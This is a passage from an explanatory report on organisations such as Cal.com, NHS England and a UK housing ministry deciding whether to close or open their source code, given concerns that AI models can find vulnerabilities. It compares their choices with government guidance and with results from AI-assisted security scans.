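Cal.com's rules for researchers also make public reports less likely. *Security at Cal.com* authorizes testing only on a separate copy of the service and forbids automated scanners unless the company sets up a sandbox. Researchers may not reveal a flaw until the company has resolved it. These rules protect real customers' data, but a researcher who follows them might have to keep an unfixed flaw secret for months. The company also excludes reports of cross-site scripting, so the August flaw would not have qualified even if it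 had affected the hosted service.

In 2022, Cal.com directed researchers to report vulnerabilities through the advisories page of its public repository, according to a copy of its instructions on FireBounty, a directory of vulnerability disclosure policies. Researchers now use a less public channel, Bugcrowd, which is a commercial service for handling vulnerability reports. Self-hosters needed public advisories to know when to update, but customers of the hosted service have nothing to install, so Cal.com can fix a flaw there without announcing it.

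Flaws like Cal.com's also occur in closed-source booking and meeting services. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-94510* (2026) described a critical flaw in Microsoft Bookings that let an attacker gain extra privileges by changing an identifier. It is the same class of flaw as the webhook flaw in Cal.com's public code. The Bookings flaw has a public entry, but other flaws stay unknown for much longer.

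*tl;dv (Too Lazy; Didn't Validate)* (BobDaHacker, 2026) describes a flaw in a service that records and transcribes meetings. Any logged-in user could read the records of 181,874 meetings, and at any time about 1,000 calls in progress exposed enough information for a stranger to join. BobDaHacker reported the flaw on January 28 and received no reply from the company's technical chief. The database was still open in July, and customers had no public warning until the post appeared in August.

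Eight months without a report of a serious flaw would be weak evidence that Cal.com's hosted service is secure, because fewer people can examine private code. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the service has a serious flaw, and that outsiders would find and report such a flaw within eight months 60% of the time if the code were public, but 15% of the time if it were private. After eight months without a report, the chance of a serious flaw would fall to 29% with public code, but only to 46% with private code.

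Cal.com pays an outside firm for a penetration test every year and receives a report confirming that it has fixed the problems found, but it has not published the results. At the public repository's old pace of almost nine changes a day, the program would change more than 3,000 times between tests.

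## Other organisations that faced the same choice

Fifteen days after Cal.com's announcement, NHS England, which runs the public health service in England, ordered its teams to make their public code private. Like Cal.com, it cited the danger from new AI models. Other parts of the British government disagreed, and one ministry opened the code of a live system later that year.

### NHS England's order

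Since 2017, government policy in Britain has generally required public bodies to publish the code they write so that others can reuse and improve it. NHS England's standard requires new code to be "open and reusable". On April 29, 2026, NHS England sent staff a guidance note, SDLC-8, with the opposite rule. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, NHS England wrote that "all source code repositories must be private by default" from May 11.

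A team could keep a repository public only if it had an "explicit and exceptional need" and the organization's Engineering Board formally approved. Teams had one week, until the end of May 6, to ask for an exemption. The same board had approved the order, according to The Register's *NHS to close-source GitHub repos over AI, security concerns*.

NHS England argued in the note that public repositories make it easier to disclose code, design decisions and configuration details by accident. It thought AI had increased this risk because models such as Mythos could now read large amounts of code and reason about it. The rule was to apply while NHS England assessed the effect of such models. A spokesperson called the rule temporary and said NHS England would still publish code where there was "a clear need".

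Neowin's *Is this the end?* reported that Cal.com had closed its code "for the exact same reasons" as NHS England, but NHS England's concerns were broader. Pumfleet mainly feared flaws in Cal.com's program, while NHS England also feared that its staff might reveal details of how its systems were set up, which could happen even in a repository that contains only documentation.

### The flaws reported to NHS England

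NHS England issued the note after researchers with access to Mythos warned it about vulnerabilities, according to HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers. The warning came from Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, who runs the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that works to protect open source software. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) traces the reports to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for Mythos.

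Harbuz said the flaws were "not unique to the NHS" but could seriously affect services that the public uses. He also said restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

He is probably right if the flaws were in components that many organisations share. Closing an NHS website's repository hides only its list of components, and an attacker can still try an exploit on every NHS site until the NHS installs a fixed version. It is unclear from HSJ's account whether some of the flaws were in code the NHS wrote itself. If they were, closing the repositories could have hidden more.

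NHS England had started to move away from open source before Mythos existed. In December 2025 it took down the web pages that set out its open source policy. A spokesperson called this a routine clean-up, but a source told Digital Health News that the reasons were security and a lack of staff to maintain open source projects (*NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*). As at Cal.com, Mythos may have hastened a change that some people in the organisation already wanted.

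### Objections and support

Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's digital unit, made the fullest case against the order on his blog, shkspr.mobi. He argued that most of the repositories held nothing an attacker could use. They were mainly data sets, internal tools, guidance, research software and page designs.

This is a good objection to a blanket order, which treats a style guide like the code for a patient service. It is weaker as an argument that openness makes the NHS safer, because outsiders can't find security flaws in code that has none. The main loss from closing such a repository is that others can't reuse it. One of Eden's readers had found an NHS module for running websites "quite helpful".

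Eden also argued that the order came too late, since others had already copied the code. He helped make sure that every NHS repository was backed up, and the licenses allow anyone to republish the copies. A developer known as Jonty keeps a public list of repositories that the British government has removed, with copies of them. In *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)*, the technology writer List (2026) looked through the copies and found "more a collection of flotsam and jetsam than a trove of state secrets", which also supports Eden's first point. But the copies are no reason to publish new code, which the order also covered.

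He also pointed out that the NHS had published the code of its COVID-19 contact tracing app when it released the app, and that this caused no security incidents despite scrutiny from hostile governments. That is an impressive record for an app on millions of phones, but it dates from before attackers had today's AI tools. His claim that AI works just as well on closed code contradicts the tests on web applications.

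The campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) objected within days. Its policy manager, Johannes Näder, argued in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that closing repositories "only limits who can help find and fix problems". An open letter against the order had 74 signatures when Digital Health News reported on it in early May, and more than 2,000 by mid-May. Beedell's separate petition to Parliament, *Reverse NHS England's decision to make its code repositories closed-source*, had 101 signatures by June and needed 10,000 for a government response.

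Digital Health News wrote that cybersecurity experts supported caution, but quoted only one. Saif Abed, whose firm advises on health service security, called the order "a sensible temporary step". He expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to reduce it. Harbuz, the security specialist who had found the flaws, opposed the closure.

### The Government Digital Service's advice

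On May 14, three days after NHS England's deadline, the science ministry and the Government Digital Service, which sets standards for the government's online services, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The paper did not name NHS England, but it warned against leaders who "reach for blanket closure in response to uncertainty".

GDS advised public bodies to keep their code open by default. It reasoned that the main danger is flaws in running systems and teams that can't fix them quickly. Publishing code does not create those flaws, but GDS accepted that it can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and that AI may increase this effect. GDS gave no measurements, but "modestly" fits the tests on real web applications better than it fits Hex Security's estimate.

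GDS did accept closure under certain conditions. A team must first meet a minimum standard:

- The code has a named owner and a maintenance plan.
- Outsiders have a clear way to report vulnerabilities.
- The repository contains no passwords or other secrets, and automatic checks keep them out.
- The system is secure by design, and tools scan it for vulnerabilities.
- The team has deadlines for fixing serious flaws and can show that it meets them.

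The team may then keep code private if publishing it would create "a specific, credible route to harm". It has to write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what publication would add, and how harm could realistically follow. The exception should be narrow and time-limited, and somebody should have to reapprove it periodically.

A program that flags suspicious benefit claims could meet this test, because a fraudster could use the code to learn which claims trigger a check and then submit claims just below the limit. A team that only says AI might find something in its code would fail. A team that lacks the staff to fix flaws would also fail, because GDS says such a team should get more resources or retire the system.

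NHS England's order instead closed everything by default and required a justification only from teams that wanted to keep their code public. Cal.com is not a public body, but it would pass part of the test, since the January login flaw shows a realistic route from public code to customers' data. It would have more trouble with the time limit, because it set no review date.

GDS also warned that closing code can be hard to reverse. Once a team works in private, its code diverges from the public version, and preparing it for publication takes more and more work. Cal.com's production code had already diverged from its public code before the company moved to closed source.

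Kimmich and John, writing for the Open Source Security Foundation, treat the British advice as reaching the same conclusion as a European Commission plan from July. That plan encourages organizations to use AI to find and fix flaws faster. But AI can scan private code too, so the plan does not settle whether organizations should publish their code.

### What AI found in public government code

Later scans showed that many public bodies were not meeting GDS's standard. The security company ControlPlane used Claude models to search 349 public codebases from 33 public sector organizations. It found exposed credentials or other vulnerabilities in two-thirds of them, according to *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026).

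In one case, the Planning Inspectorate had left working credentials for its Microsoft systems in code on GitHub for 18 months. The credentials gave access to every site where it stored documents on Microsoft SharePoint.

This is the kind of accident NHS England feared, and it weakens Eden's claim that most public repositories are harmless, because even a dull program can contain a valuable password. A private repository would have kept the password from outsiders. But once a password has been public, the owner has to cancel it even if they close the repository, because somebody may have copied it.

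The case also casts doubt on how closely anyone was reading government code. An outside researcher did find the credentials, as supporters of openness would hope, but only after a year and a half. A criminal could have found them at any time before then.

The government also searched its own public code. *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly hackathons in which departments used frontier models and built their own scanning tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* says the teams reported 407 findings across nine departments, including ways to bypass logins and run code on government servers. By early December, iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) reported a larger total across 18 departments, which may include the earlier findings.

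The departments found and fixed hundreds of flaws without first hiding their code, so closure was not the only practical response. But because the code was public, anyone with a similar model could have found the flaws before the departments ran their scans, which supports the case for closure.

### NHS England since May

NHS England has not publicly reversed its order. Eden counted nearly 200 closed repositories in mid-May (*GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*), while other counts at the time exceeded 850. Kimmich and John report this range and add that the closure was only partial.

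Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, reports that at least 152 more repositories had disappeared from four NHS-related organisations since the beginning of September. About a third of these organisations' repositories had gone since May. The missing material includes code and documentation for vaccinations, screening and family doctors' services, and the programs that produce some health statistics.

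Näder's figures come from Jonty's list, which shows that a repository is no longer at its old public address but not why. Some projects may have moved or ended. One of Eden's readers also said that the health ministry is absorbing NHS England, which could lead it to reorganise some of its code. Still, routine tidying is unlikely to explain why a third of all repositories left their public addresses in six months. NHS England seems to be carrying out its order gradually, and has not narrowed or withdrawn it.

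GDS could not stop this. NHS England has considerable independence from the rest of government, and Kimmich and John say central standards are enforced inconsistently. Eden suggested giving GDS a veto over such decisions. He had also made a Freedom of Information request for NHS England's internal discussions, but had no answer by September.

The temporary measure is now almost seven months old. Kimmich and John argue that a closure based on one restricted model soon loses its justification, because models that anyone can download catch up within months. But if hiding code works at all, it becomes more useful as more attackers get strong models, so their argument is stronger against a closure meant to buy time. Such a closure helps if the organization uses the time to fix its systems before attackers catch up, and NHS England has not said what it has fixed.

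### A ministry that opened its code

The housing ministry made the opposite choice in 2026. It published the code for its internal system for data from Homes for Ukraine, a scheme in which people in Britain take in Ukrainian refugees. The code was private at first for commercial reasons. *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source* (Stevens, 2026), written by the team's lead developer, describes how the ministry published it.

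The developers first reviewed the code and ran automatic scanners, which found no secrets or vulnerabilities. They replaced realistic names and email addresses in the test data and checked their plan with the ministry's security team. They decided reviewing every past change would take too long, so they copied the current files into a new repository and kept the old history private.

The new repository also had to be hard to tamper with, because the team uses it to send new versions to the live system. Only team members can propose or approve changes. Researchers can still read the code and report flaws through the ministry's usual channel. Publishing the code brought some free security scanning from GitHub, and the team's tests now run twice as fast because GitHub gives public projects more computing power.

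Cal.com could not have used the same clean start, because its full history was already public. But the ministry's approach shows that an organisation can let people read its code without letting them contribute. That avoids the work of reviewing AI-written patches, although the ministry's stated reason was the safety of its live system, not AI. It is too early to tell whether outsiders will find flaws that the ministry missed.

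### Companies and open source projects

Cal.com's decision made at least one other company reconsider its plans. Secure Agentics, a security company, had always intended to publish its first product as open source. Some customers need to read every line of a program before they allow it on their systems. Two weeks after Cal.com's announcement, Corbridge wrote in *Update #47* that the decision and Mythos had "forced us to sit down and discuss" the plan.

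The company was considering whether to publish everything, scan the code with AI before publishing it, or keep the parts that handle customer data private and release a smaller community version, much as Cal.com did with Cal.diy. Corbridge had not decided. He was concerned about security, not copying or the work of handling contributions.

Discourse publicly refused to close its code, as did Thunderbird Appointment, a scheduling service like Cal.com. curl and Discourse limited vulnerability reports and rewards in response to the number of AI-assisted reports, which is a different problem from attackers reading the code. None of these organizations said it was closing code because AI made it easier to copy, although critics suspected this was Cal.com's motive.

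### How the cases compare

| Organization | Decision | Data at risk | Does the code run a live service? | Outside readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal.com | Closed its production code | Bookings, contact details and access to calendars | Yes | Researchers, contributors and self-hosters |
| NHS England | Made code private by default | Patients' data in some services, none in many repositories | Some of it | Researchers and developers who reuse the code |
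| Housing ministry | Opened its code | Records from a refugee scheme | Yes | None before publication |
| Discourse | Stayed open | Private messages and accounts | Yes | Hundreds of contributors over 13 years |
| Secure Agentics | Undecided in spring 2026 | Customers' data | Not yet released | None yet |

Data sensitivity does not explain why these organizations chose differently. The housing ministry's records are at least as sensitive as most Cal.com bookings, and Discourse also hosts private conversations. Whether the code runs a live service also explains little, since organizations with live services decided both ways.

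Outside help with security explains a little more of why these organisations chose differently. Discourse had received security patches from outsiders for years and would lose that help by closing its code. But Cal.com also had useful outside researchers, and the ministry opened its code before it had any.

The organisations differed most clearly in how confident they were that they could find and fix their own flaws. The ministry scanned its code and found no vulnerabilities before publishing it, and Discourse relied on its own AI scans. Cal.com did not trust its scanners to find everything, and NHS England reportedly doubted that it had enough staff. This pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, but it fits GDS's view that an organisation's ability to fix flaws matters more than whether its code is public.

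Cal.com and NHS England withdrew code over concerns about AI within a month of each other, but it is too soon to say from two cases that Cal.com began a trend. NHS England did not cite Cal.com in the published parts of its order, and researchers had warned it separately. Secure Agentics is better evidence of Cal.com's influence, but it had not decided to follow.

The small number of known closures is also weak evidence against a trend. Cal.com attracted attention because it closed a popular project that thousands of people had copied. A young company that drops a plan to publish the code of its first product could easily go unnoticed, because it has no public repository to remove and no contributors to object.
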